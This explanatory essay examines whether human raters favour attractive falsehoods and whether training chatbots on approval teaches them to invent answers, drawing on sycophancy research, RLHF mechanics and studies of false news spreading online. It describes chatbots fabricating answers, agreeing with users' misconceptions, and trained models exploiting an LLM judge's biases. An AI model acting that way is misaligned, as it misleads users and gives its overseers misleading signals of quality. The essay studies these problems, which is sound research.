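# Human preference for attractive falsehoods and what it means for training AI on human approval

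## The claim and how training on approval works

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare or score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they favour. But people do not always favour the true answer. An attractive falsehood is a false claim that people tend to choose, share or rate highly because of some quality other than its truth. It may be pleasing, confident or surprising, or it may fit what they already think. The worry is that training on approval teaches chatbots to produce such falsehoods. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2021, and the evidence is mixed.

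A user might ask a chatbot for the result of a football final played months after the model's training data ends. The chatbot could answer, "I have no information about that match," or it could invent a winner, a score and a late penalty. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (*Fool Me, Fool Me*, 2024) showed people roughly similar pairs of answers, told them that one of the two was false, and found that they still chose the false one most of the time. A company that trained a model on those choices would reward invention and penalise abstention, which means admitting that it does not know.

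### Believing, sharing, preferring, failing to notice

The phrase "people prefer falsehoods" can describe at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

A person may simply believe the false claim. A user who reads the made-up score and repeats it to a colleague in good faith needs a correction or a source to check it against.

People can share a claim because it is funny, or because a friend would enjoy it, without having formed a view on whether it is true. A correction does little for someone who never believed the claim. An intervention at the moment of sharing might help, such as a reminder to think about accuracy or a change in what the platform promotes.

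People can also prefer a falsehood while knowing it is false. Disinformation researchers generally assume that people who spread a false claim believe it. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues distinguish their work from that research because their participants knew from the instructions that one answer was false. Better fact-checking doesn't help in this case, because the person already has the facts. A developer would have to ask people which answer is more accurate instead of which they prefer, or score truth separately and give it priority over preference.

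Finally, a person may rate a false answer highly because they didn't notice the error. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked crowd-workers to choose between a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's misconception and an answer that corrected it. The workers could not use the internet or other fact-checking tools. They tended to pick the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's conversation, so a wish to see their own stated opinion confirmed is not the obvious explanation for their mistakes. The natural remedies are time, search tools and expert knowledge, all of which cost money.

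Preference data, the stored records of which answers people preferred, usually do not show whether someone knowingly chose a false answer or was fooled by it. A typical record holds the question, the answers and the winner, so it looks the same whether the person knew the football score was invented or believed it. A developer who finds false answers winning in a dataset therefore still does not know which remedy to use.

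Sycophancy, one family of attractive falsehoods, is agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or good judgment call for correction. Sharma and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any case where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. The invented football score is not sycophancy in the narrower sense, because the user had no opinion for the chatbot to agree with. It would be if the user had written "Spain won, didn't they?" and the chatbot had agreed. Social sycophancy is undue affirmation of a user's actions or self-image, such as warm support for a reckless plan to quit a job. It is harder to measure than agreement with a factual error because there is often no answer key.

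### From ratings to a changed model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what this looks like with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model in its raw state. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers first fine-tune such a model on sample questions with good answers, so that it replies and then stops. The result is the base policy: the language model as it stands before anyone optimises it against ratings. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever selects the next action, which here means the next piece of text.)

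Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the base policy so that its answers score higher on a model of human approval. The standard version follows the method OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. **Sampling.** The developer gives the model a prompt and draws several answers. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random. For InstructGPT, OpenAI drew between four and nine answers per prompt.
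2. **Choosing.** A rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, says which answer is better or puts them all in order. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is (Anthropic's early one had an eight-point scale), but training commonly keeps only the winner.
3. **Training a reward model.** The developer takes a copy of the language model and changes its output from text to a single number, then trains it on the comparisons until it predicts how highly people would rate an answer.
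4. **Optimising.** The language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. This repeats many times.

OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation. These cover only a small part of what people ask a chatbot, so the reward model has to generalise. If raters prefer confident, specific answers across thousands of comparisons, it may learn to score confidence highly on questions that no rater saw.

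Lambert points out that the answer a rater chooses is only better than the alternatives on the screen. It may be clearer or safer, or merely less wrong, and sometimes all the answers offered are incorrect.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score, here the reward r, and makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

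P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should prefer A. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives 0.5. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap between them.

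Training applies the formula in reverse, from choices to scores. Suppose that 70 raters in 100 choose the invented football score over the abstention. The score gap that best fits those choices is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85, so a reward model that fits them exactly scores the invention 0.85 higher. The 30 raters who preferred the honest answer make the gap smaller but cannot reverse it. The calculation has no separate term for truth, so truth affects the scores only to the extent that raters reward it.

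The optimisation step has a brake. The developer does not maximise reward alone but this quantity:

average reward − β × (distance from the base policy)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure that compares the probabilities the new model and the base policy assign to the new model's answers. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty is needed because a reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and optimisation tends to exploit its flaws. Lambert gives the example of models that learn to repeat rare pieces of text that happen to score well because of some quirk of training.

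The penalty for departing from the base policy works much better against gibberish than against plausible inventions. A base policy almost never produces gibberish, so learning to produce it incurs a large penalty. If the policy already makes up football scores fairly often, the penalty for doing so more often is small. Optimisation can therefore amplify a modest bias in the ratings while staying close to the base policy.

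### Other signals, and what developers use in 2026

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this is possible because the optimisation problem above has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward for an answer in terms of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the base policy. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and still depends on the raters' preferences, so if 70 per cent of them favour invented scores, the model is trained to fit that preference.

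A thumbs-up differs in that it marks a single answer as good or bad, without comparing it to another, and usually comes from the person who asked the question. The second difference may matter more. Lambert lists an open question, which he credits to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, since having different people do the two might reduce sycophancy. He writes that whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them to compare versions of a product depends on the application.

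An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers in place of a human rater, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. Judges are cheap and do not get tired. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while AI-generated data are biased but not very noisy. A judge might catch an attractive falsehood that a hurried worker misses, but a judge biased towards confident prose will favour it every time.

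Much also depends on the rubric. Lambert reprints one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One of its ten criteria, a hard rule, is that the answer should convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". None requires the artefacts to exist. Accuracy appears only once, inside a criterion about clear and coherent writing, which has the weaker label "principle".

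Some training doesn't use approval. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is right. *Relax* (2026), a paper on training software, gives unit tests for code and symbolic checkers for mathematics as the standard examples. This kind of training has grown fastest since late 2024, and it weakens the worry about approval wherever it applies, but it has limited use for advice, opinion or open-ended explanation. For those, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that research is moving towards LLM judges with weighted rubrics, and it cites other 2026 work in which trained models learned to exploit the judge's biases.

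All of these methods are in use in 2026, but outsiders cannot see in what proportions. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book treats RLHF as one part of a longer process with many rounds. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose training is unusually well documented, went through a final stage that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Open projects tend to use DPO on comparisons made by a language model. Large companies still buy human comparisons and regard them as a competitive advantage, but they do not publish how much weight they give them relative to AI-made ones. Human ratings therefore still contribute to chatbot training, alongside AI-made comparisons and checkable problems.

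### The argument as a chain

The claim that approval teaches chatbots to produce falsehoods has five links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **People favour some falsehoods.** The evidence is what spreads on social networks, together with experiments on what people believe, share and choose.
2. **Their ratings show it.** This is not the same claim, because a rater works under instructions and for pay. Testing it means going through recorded preference data and checking which answers were true.
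3. **The reward model learns it.** A researcher can give the reward model a true and a false answer to the same question and see which scores higher.
4. **Optimisation enlarges it.** Mathematics can show when this should happen. Only training runs that measure truthfulness before and after can show whether it does.
5. **Users meet the result.** Here the evidence comes from tests of released chatbots and from what companies disclose when something goes wrong.

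A failure at any link weakens the conclusion. People who share a false headline for fun may be quite careful when someone pays them to compare two answers about tax. Raters may reward both agreement and truth, as Sharma and colleagues found in one large dataset, and the net effect then depends on which they reward more and how often the two conflict. A later round of training on checkable questions may undo some of the damage. Even if each step is plausible, the argument as a whole can be fairly weak. If each of the five links had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time, though these figures are only an illustration and the links are surely not independent.

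Evidence that assistants are sycophantic also doesn't establish that training on approval made them so. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested in 2023, all of which had been trained with human feedback. That is consistent with approval being the cause. But when they followed the training of one of the five, Anthropic's Claude 2, they found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and concluded that the earlier stages probably contributed. Some forms of it then increased during reinforcement learning. They argue that if the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, training should have removed it, and it did not. This supports the claim that approval failed to correct a fault, which is weaker than the claim that approval created it. The difference may not matter much to a user who gets a wrong answer, but a developer who wants to fix the problem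 needs to know which it is.

Models also produce false statements for reasons unrelated to approval. Their training text contains errors and ends at some date. Because they are built to continue text plausibly, they will often answer a question about last night's final with something that looks like a match report. A model with no approval training could invent the score, the winner and a late penalty, so a chatbot's false answer is not by itself evidence about the effect of ratings. To show that approval training caused it, a researcher has to compare the trained model with the same model before that training, or with a copy trained on a different reward.

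## How false and true news spread online

The largest body of evidence on whether people favour falsehoods comes from social networks, which record what millions of people choose to pass on. The best-known study of that record, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), found that false news on Twitter (now X) travelled "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". Later work has narrowed that finding, and researchers who drew their posts from a different set of fact-checkers got the opposite result.

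### The 2018 Twitter study

Vosoughi and colleagues took verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact. They put each verdict on a five-point scale and counted the bottom two points as false, the top two as true and the middle one as mixed. Where two organisations had checked the same claim, their verdicts agreed 95 to 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched Twitter's archive for replies that linked to one of the six sites. They traced each reply to a tweet making a checked claim, then collected its retweets and other tweets with the same link, picture or text.

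The study counted cascades, each consisting of one original post and the unbroken chain of reposts that follows from it. If ten people independently post a claim and nobody reposts it, the claim has ten cascades, each of size one. The search covered 2006 to 2017 and found about 126,000 cascades, involving about 3 million people and 2,448 claims. Of those claims, 1,699 were false, 490 true and 259 mixed.

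The paper compares four properties of a cascade. Size is the number of users in it, depth is the length of the longest chain of reposts, and breadth is the largest number of users who are the same number of reposts away from the original. Structural virality is the average distance between pairs of users. It is low when everybody reposts the original directly and high when the claim passes from person to person.

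False cascades scored higher on all four measures. The largest false cascade involved 46,895 users and the largest true one 1,649. Dividing participants by cascades gives an average of about 43 people for a false cascade and 8 for a true one. The truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people. This often-quoted figure calls for some caution because it can only be based on true cascades with between 1,500 and 1,649 users, and there were probably few of them. False political news spread further and faster than false news on any other subject.

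Most cascades, however, never got a single retweet. The paper's supplement puts the share at about 61 per cent for false cascades and 75 per cent for true ones. By the paper's own statistical test, this difference of 13 percentage points is the largest gap between the two size distributions. The most common advantage of a false claim was therefore that somebody retweeted it at all.

The people who spread false news had fewer followers than those who spread true news, and were less active, less often verified and newer to the site, so well-connected users do not explain the gap. After controlling for such characteristics of the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a falsehood. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.71, which compares false claims with true and mixed ones together. When retweets are rare, an odds ratio is nearly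 the same as a ratio of probabilities. But if people retweeted half of all true claims, odds 1.71 times higher would mean retweeting 63 per cent of false ones, only about a quarter more.

Bots don't seem to account for the difference either. A detection algorithm flagged 13.2 per cent of accounts as bots, and the researchers removed these before the main analysis. When they added them back, true and false news both spread faster, by roughly the same amount.

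"The spread of true and false news online" favors novelty as the explanation for why false news spread more widely than true news. The researchers took about 5,000 users who had retweeted a checked claim and sampled about 25,000 tweets that those users could have seen in the previous 60 days. They used a statistical model trained on 10 million tweets to describe each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. They then measured a claim's novelty by how far its topic mixture was from that of the user's recent feed. False claims scored as more novel than true ones on all three distance measures they tried.

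This measures how unfamiliar the subject matter is, which is not quite the same as surprise. A false report of a politician's death could surprise somebody who reads about that politician all day and still score as familiar. The researchers therefore also studied people's replies, matching the words against a dictionary that links about 140,000 English words to emotions. Replies to false claims contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true claims contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The difference was much larger for surprise than for any other emotion.

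Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets", or that it is the only reason false and true news spread differently. False claims might be more novel and also funnier, angrier or better suited to a political fight. Separating those influences requires experiments in which researchers control what people see.

### Cascades of the same size

The greater depth, breadth and speed of false news may be a single finding, because a cascade that reaches more people will usually also be deeper and broader. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the Twitter data by comparing true and false cascades with the same number of users, and the structural differences disappeared. Images, videos, news stories and petitions still spread in different patterns after the same matching, so the method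 can detect differences where they exist.

Ugander explained the result to Stanford Engineering with an example of two stories, one false and one true, that each reach 100 people. The false story was more likely to get that far, but you can't tell which is which from the pattern of who passed the story to whom. Matching cascades by size can't show whether this holds for the very largest false cascades, because no true cascade in the data came close to 46,895 users.

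The remaining difference is infectiousness, the average number of further people each sharer leads to share a claim. In the slides for his talk *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains why infectiousness alone would not change the shape of cascades of the same size. In a standard epidemic model, a cascade of four people requires three transmissions and four people who eventually stop spreading the claim. Whether the four form a chain or a star depends on who passes the claim to whom. Higher infectiousness makes each transmission more likely but doesn't affect who makes it.

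A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in reach. Suppose each person who shares a claim leads on average R others to share it, with R below 1, so that every cascade eventually dies out. The expected number of participants is then

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

In this simple model, the average cascade has about 8 people when R is 0.88 and about 43 when R is 0.977. Those are the average sizes of true and false cascades in the Twitter data, so an 11 per cent difference in R is enough to produce a fivefold difference in reach. The two values of R are only an illustration, and real cascades are messier because a few accounts have enormous followings. Still, comparing cascade sizes probably exaggerates how much more people like passing on falsehoods.

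Another weakness affects the structural results but not the result for size. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster, even when the user found the post through somebody else, so Vosoughi and colleagues reconstructed the path from follower lists. For example, if Carol followed Bob but not Alice, and retweeted Alice's post after Bob did, they assumed she got it from Bob. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that such reconstructions rest on many assumptions and that larger cascades leave more room for error.

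Other studies mostly agree with the original paper. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that fake news had higher structural virality than true news on Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) examined trees of replies on Twitter in Chile during the 2019 protests and the pandemic. Reply trees for false content grew as large in two hours as those for true content did in six, although a reply may well be a rebuttal. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that false rumours on Twitter also lasted longer, about 150 hours on average compared with 72 for true ones. But all of these studies depend on someone's choice of which claims to check.

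### How the choice of posts can reverse the result

In January 2021 Twitter launched Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, a pilot programme in which volunteers could label any tweet as misleading or not misleading and attach a note explaining why. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) examined 15,256 tweets that volunteers had checked by the end of February 2022. Tweets labelled misleading averaged 1,478 retweets, compared with 2,478 for the others. After controlling for the author's followers, the age of the account, the tone of the tweet and similar factors, the researchers estimated that misleading tweets received 36.62 per cent fewer retweets.

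The notes are very unlikely to have caused this, because most of Twitter's 41.5 million daily users in the United States never saw one. The pilot had about 3,250 contributors.

Two honest groups of checkers could reach opposite conclusions about the same platform. Suppose the platform holds 1,000 false posts and 1,000 true ones. Of each kind, 100 posts get 1,000 reposts apiece and the other 900 get 10 each, so true and false posts are equally popular.

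Professional fact-checkers examine 100 false posts and 100 true ones. They check false claims that are already spreading, so half of the false posts they pick are widely shared. They check true claims that sound odd, however far they have spread, and only a tenth of those posts are widely shared.

Volunteers also examine 100 false posts and 100 true ones. They flag any false post they come across, so a tenth of the false posts they examine are hits. But they defend a true post only when it is prominent and under attack, and half of the true posts they examine are hits.

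| Posts in the sample | Average reposts, false | Average reposts, true |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the platform | 109 | 109 |
| Chosen by professionals | 505 | 109 |
| Chosen by volunteers | 109 | 505 |

Every verdict in the example is correct. The error comes entirely from which posts the fact-checkers chose, so even complete agreement on the verdicts would not prevent it.

Something like this probably happened on Birdwatch. Volunteers labelled 94 per cent of the tweets misleading and only 872 not misleading, and people probably write notes defending a tweet mainly when it is prominent. As a related but partial explanation, Drolsbach and Pröllochs say that volunteers tended to check posts from influential accounts, while professionals tended to check rumours shared by less influential ones.

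The two studies differ in other ways. "Misleading" is a broader label than "false", since the volunteers could apply it to tweets that were satirical, outdated or missing context. The Birdwatch analysis used the first note on each tweet, so one volunteer's opinion decided the label. Its tweets also come from 2021 and 2022, and Twitter had changed since 2012. Selection can explain the reversal, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

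Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated this problem and built a second sample to test for it. They ran an automated rumour detector on about 3 million English-language tweets from 2016 until it found 300 candidates. Three students, working separately, discarded those that were not rumours or that one of the six organisations had already checked. That left 169 rumours with 13,240 cascades. The students researched each rumour on the web to judge whether it was true, and all three agreed on 90 per cent of them. False rumours again spread further, faster and deeper than true ones.

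This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not create the result by themselves. The second sample is still selective, because it contains only claims that a detector flagged as rumours, and the authors accept that it may favour claims with a visible following. Neither sample includes ordinary true news, such as an election result that nobody disputes. The finding is therefore about how false claims spread compared with true claims that looked doubtful enough to investigate.

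Later research on Community Notes had the same difficulty. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when notes became visible to all American users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. After the worldwide expansion, posts that volunteers checked drew fewer retweets and likes, whether they were misleading or not. Among authors whom volunteers had checked both before and after the expansion, the decline disappeared. At least part of the apparent change in users' behaviour therefore came from a change in whose posts volunteers checked.

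Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that the roll-out had reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggest this was because notes arrived after the period of fastest spread. A later paper, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated what would have happened to each post without its note, using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparable posts. It reports sizable reductions in engagement once a note was attached. The two results are compatible if notes reduce engagement among the people who see them, but most people see the post before its note appears.

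The drop in sharing in the later result suggests that at least some would-be sharers had believed the claim, since a correction should matter little to people who share purely for fun. It could also mean that they did not want their friends to see them sharing something with a correction attached.

### A few accounts do much of the spreading

A small minority of users start a disproportionate share of news cascades, so average figures for true and false news can wrongly suggest that the ordinary user has a mild taste for falsehood. In the 2018 data, about 94 per cent of the users who started a cascade started only one, but one account started 4,717 false cascades, or 6 per cent of the total. Just 1.7 per cent of the users who started false cascades started a fifth of them. True cascades were somewhat less concentrated, with 3.9 per cent of starters behind a fifth of them, though Vosoughi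 and colleagues hesitate to draw strong conclusions from the difference.

Exposure is also concentrated. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that a very small fraction of the voters they followed accounted for most of the exposure to fake-news sites and most of the sharing. In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) found that most of the Facebook users they studied shared no fake-news articles during the same campaign, and that older people shared more of them. Researchers doing this kind of work need to know who is behind an account. For *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) built their panel by matching American voter records to Twitter accounts on full name and location.

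Fake news can also be a tiny part of what circulates, even in politics. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* looked at 60 million tweets around the 2017 French presidential election and found 4,888 shares of links to stories that the newspaper *Le Monde* had listed as fake. That is about one tweet in 12,000, though the list may have missed many such stories. Even so, users shared each fake story 27 times on average, compared with 7 times for each article debunking one.

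Cascades give extra weight to people who share often. Someone who posts fifty hoaxes a day is counted fifty times, while someone who reads a hoax and scrolls past isn't counted. False news could therefore spread better than true news even if most people, when asked, would choose the true version, so its spread doesn't necessarily show what most people would approve of.

### Reposts as evidence of preference

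People can repost a story without believing it, whether for fun, to provoke an argument or to find out if anyone knows whether it is true. Vosoughi and colleagues counted plain retweets and left out replies and quotations because they assumed that a retweet generally means agreement. Their data give some reason to doubt that everyone who engages with a false claim accepts it. Replies to false claims contained 13 per cent more words of disagreement than replies to true ones, though the researchers put little weight on this because such words were rare in both.

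Reposts also depend on what a platform shows people, and a platform that promotes posts that get strong reactions will show some claims to many more users. The 2018 analysis controlled for the original poster's followers and activity, but not for how Twitter ranked the posts. Some of the extra infectiousness of false news could therefore come from this ranking.

A social media feed is also very different from a rating task, because raters usually compare two answers to the same question, while true and false claims on Twitter concern different events. Somebody who retweets a false story about a shark swimming down a flooded motorway had no equally exciting true story about that motorway to share instead. A person inventing a story can pick whatever subject will get the most attention, so part of what looks like a preference for falsehood may be a preference for exciting subjects. False claims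 have less of this advantage when both answers have to address the same question, although an answer with invented details can still be more exciting than one without them.

Paid raters also have different incentives from Twitter users. They have instructions, no audience to impress and an obligation to choose, so the judgments of careful and indifferent people count along with those of enthusiastic ones. This might make raters more accurate than Twitter users, but it could also make them less accurate on subjects they know nothing about, which a Twitter user would scroll past.

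Giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up is more like reposting than comparing answers for pay is. Both a thumbs-up and a repost concern a single item, and both are voluntary, so they come from people who feel strongly enough to bother. The evidence from social networks may therefore be a better guide to what training on thumbs-up data rewards than to what training on paid comparisons rewards. However, nobody else sees the thumbs-up, so a wish to look well informed or amusing should matter less than it does for reposts.

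## Experiments on what people believe and share

In an experiment, researchers can ask people whether they believe a claim, which a record of retweets doesn't show. Most people are fairly good at telling true headlines from false ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. A typical participant rated the accuracy of about 20 headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. The true headlines got higher average ratings in 298 of the 303 results.

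### How well people judge headlines

Discernment is how much higher people rate true claims than false ones, or how much more readily they share true claims. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, ratings in these studies averaged 0.60 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones, so discernment was 0.24. To combine studies that used different scales, Pfänder and Altay divided each difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings vary. This gives an effect size called Cohen's d, which was 1.12 for discernment. If ratings of true and false headlines both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 1.12 means that a randomly chosen true headline will get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a d of zero.

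Compared with a perfect score, participants rated true headlines 0.40 too low and false headlines 0.36 too high, so they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. The pooled effect size for this lean towards scepticism was small, at 0.32.

In the studies with data on individuals, about 80 per cent of participants rated true headlines higher than false ones on average, and 12 per cent did the reverse, so these averages do not come from a few excellent judges.

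The result depends on which headlines researchers chose. Most of the studies took their false headlines from sites such as Snopes, which tend to check claims that already look doubtful. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically from news outlets as they appeared, and their participants showed less discernment and tended to believe too much. A chatbot's mistake about a tax threshold is probably harder to spot than a well-known hoax, so 1.12 may be an overestimate of how well raters catch such mistakes.

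Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, studied who makes errors when judging whether information is true. They reanalysed 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. Their method measures the ability to tell true from false separately from any general tendency to answer "true" or "false", because someone who calls everything false will catch every hoax without having that ability.

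Sultan and colleagues found that participants were right 68 per cent of the time, with almost the same accuracy for true and false headlines. These results showed no overall lean towards scepticism, unlike Pfänder and Altay's. The way the studies recorded answers may explain part of the difference. Pfänder and Altay found much less scepticism in studies with yes-or-no questions than in those with four-point scales, and Sultan and colleagues analysed every answer as a choice between true and false.

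Older people, Democrats and people who did well on analytical thinking tests were better at telling true from false. Formal education made no clear difference. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?*, a summary of the same study, familiarity had the strongest effect, with people more likely to believe a headline they remembered seeing. The summary also notes that older people share more misinformation in other research, although they judge it better.

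Two papers suggest that hiring analytical raters would not remove political bias from their judgments. Sultan and colleagues found that analytical people judged headlines more accurately, but their judgments also depended more on whether a headline suited their politics. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* also links analytical thinking to greater sensitivity to truth, but reports no link with political bias in either direction.

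Training data that is 68 per cent accurate can still be useful, because errors can cancel out. If 11 people each have a 68 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Pfänder and Altay cite earlier work in which small groups of ordinary people did as well as professional fact-checkers. A reward model averages over many raters in a similar way, so scattered mistakes do limited harm, and the damage comes from falsehoods that many raters mistake for true.

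### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1977. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the experiment, participants judged a mixture of true and false statements, such as the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, they judged further lists that mixed some of the old statements with new ones. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true.

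Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, ran a recent version with 296 American adults. Participants first rated how interesting they found 36 statements, half of them conspiracy theories and half false trivia. One trivia item said that the surname of the American Red Cross's founder was Anthony. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the truth of those 36 statements and 36 new ones on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). One earlier viewing raised the average truth rating from 2.80 to 2.95 for false trivia and from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories.

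A shift of about a tenth of a point won't turn many sceptics into believers, but people meet popular myths many times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with repetition. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found the effect of repetition after a month.

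*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review to date, covering 182 studies. Small studies with null results appeared to be missing from the literature. The average effect after correcting for this was 0.37, on a measure very similar to Cohen's d. For news headlines it was only 0.17.

The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that people are also more likely to believe text in an easier-to-read colour contrast. This suggests that smooth prose could make a false answer more believable, though colour contrast is very different from writing quality.

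Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, but much less so if people judged its truth when they first saw it. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025), Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues showed people 60 statements about invented brands and later asked them to rate the truth of those and 60 new ones. The 527 people who had only read the statements at first rated the repeated ones as truer, even when a bright red label had marked them as advertising. Repetition made no significant difference for another 519 people, who had judged the truth of each statement on first seeing it. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature, with an effect of 0.10 after an initial truth judgment and 0.42 after an unrelated task. One explanation is that people remember their earlier judgment. Such memories fade, and Bell and colleagues cite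 an experiment in which the effect returned after a week.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix preference data by asking raters about accuracy. Participants in all these experiments finish by judging whether statements are true, and repetition still affects their answers. Ye and colleagues found that warning people just before this final judgment made no reliable difference. A rater who has heard a myth for years without examining it has already had the exposure that produces the effect.

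### Agreement with what people already think

People favour information that fits their beliefs, but outside the laboratory it is hard to separate the effect of agreement from everything else that comes with a political identity. Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024), in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, avoided this problem by giving people new beliefs. In one experiment, participants read fictional evidence that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. In another, the evidence was about whether a country should join the European Union.

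Participants then played an editorial assistant at a news organisation. They received two more pieces of information, which either supported or contradicted what they had just learned, and decided which to pass on to the editor. They also rated how surprising each one was.

Supporting information was less surprising, but participants passed on more of it. The odds ratios were 1.50 for the firefighters and 1.44 for the European Union. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 50 per cent chance of sharing to 60 per cent. The effect is modest, but participants had formed these beliefs only minutes earlier, and nobody's identity depended on them.

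The result complicates the explanation that false news spread on Twitter because it was novel and surprising. Goebel and colleagues also varied whether participants had seen the information before, and this had no effect on sharing. But they report that participants did not detect the change in novelty, so the experiment is only weak evidence against the novelty explanation. In their own Twitter data, early posts about an event got more retweets than later ones, which is consistent with that explanation. People may share a story both because it is new to them and because it confirms what they think.

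In the pooled headline studies, Pfänder and Altay found that political agreement did not significantly change discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. But people rated both true and false headlines lower when the politics were uncongenial. The scepticism score was 0.78 higher for these headlines than for congenial ones. That score counts the shift once for true headlines and once for false ones, which implies that people rated each uncongenial headline about 0.39 standard deviations lower.

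By a rough calculation, an uncongenial truth keeps an advantage of 0.73 over a congenial falsehood (1.12 minus 0.39 for the effect of politics). The truth would still get the higher rating about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent when politics plays no part. Agreement should matter most on subjects raters know little about, because if their discernment fell below about 0.39, the congenial falsehood would be rated higher on average.

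Pfänder and Altay describe their participants as too sceptical of news they disliked rather than gullible about news they liked. The distinction matters for media education but is lost in preference data, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores. Penalising an unwelcome answer therefore has the same effect as rewarding a welcome one.

### Confident and exact wording

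A named source and a precise number can make a false claim more believable. Li and Fu (2026), in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, took five false claims about everyday life from a Chinese rumour-debunking site and wrote four versions of each. Each version either kept the original institution or replaced it with a phrase such as "some experts", and either kept the exact figure or replaced it with a vague expression such as "several". Each of 182 university students saw all five claims in the same version and judged whether they were true.

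| Version of the false claim | Share of judgments that rejected it |
|---|---|
| Named source, exact number | 55.1% |
| Named source, vague number | 67.4% |
| Vague source, exact number | 73.7% |
| Vague source, vague number | 77.1% |

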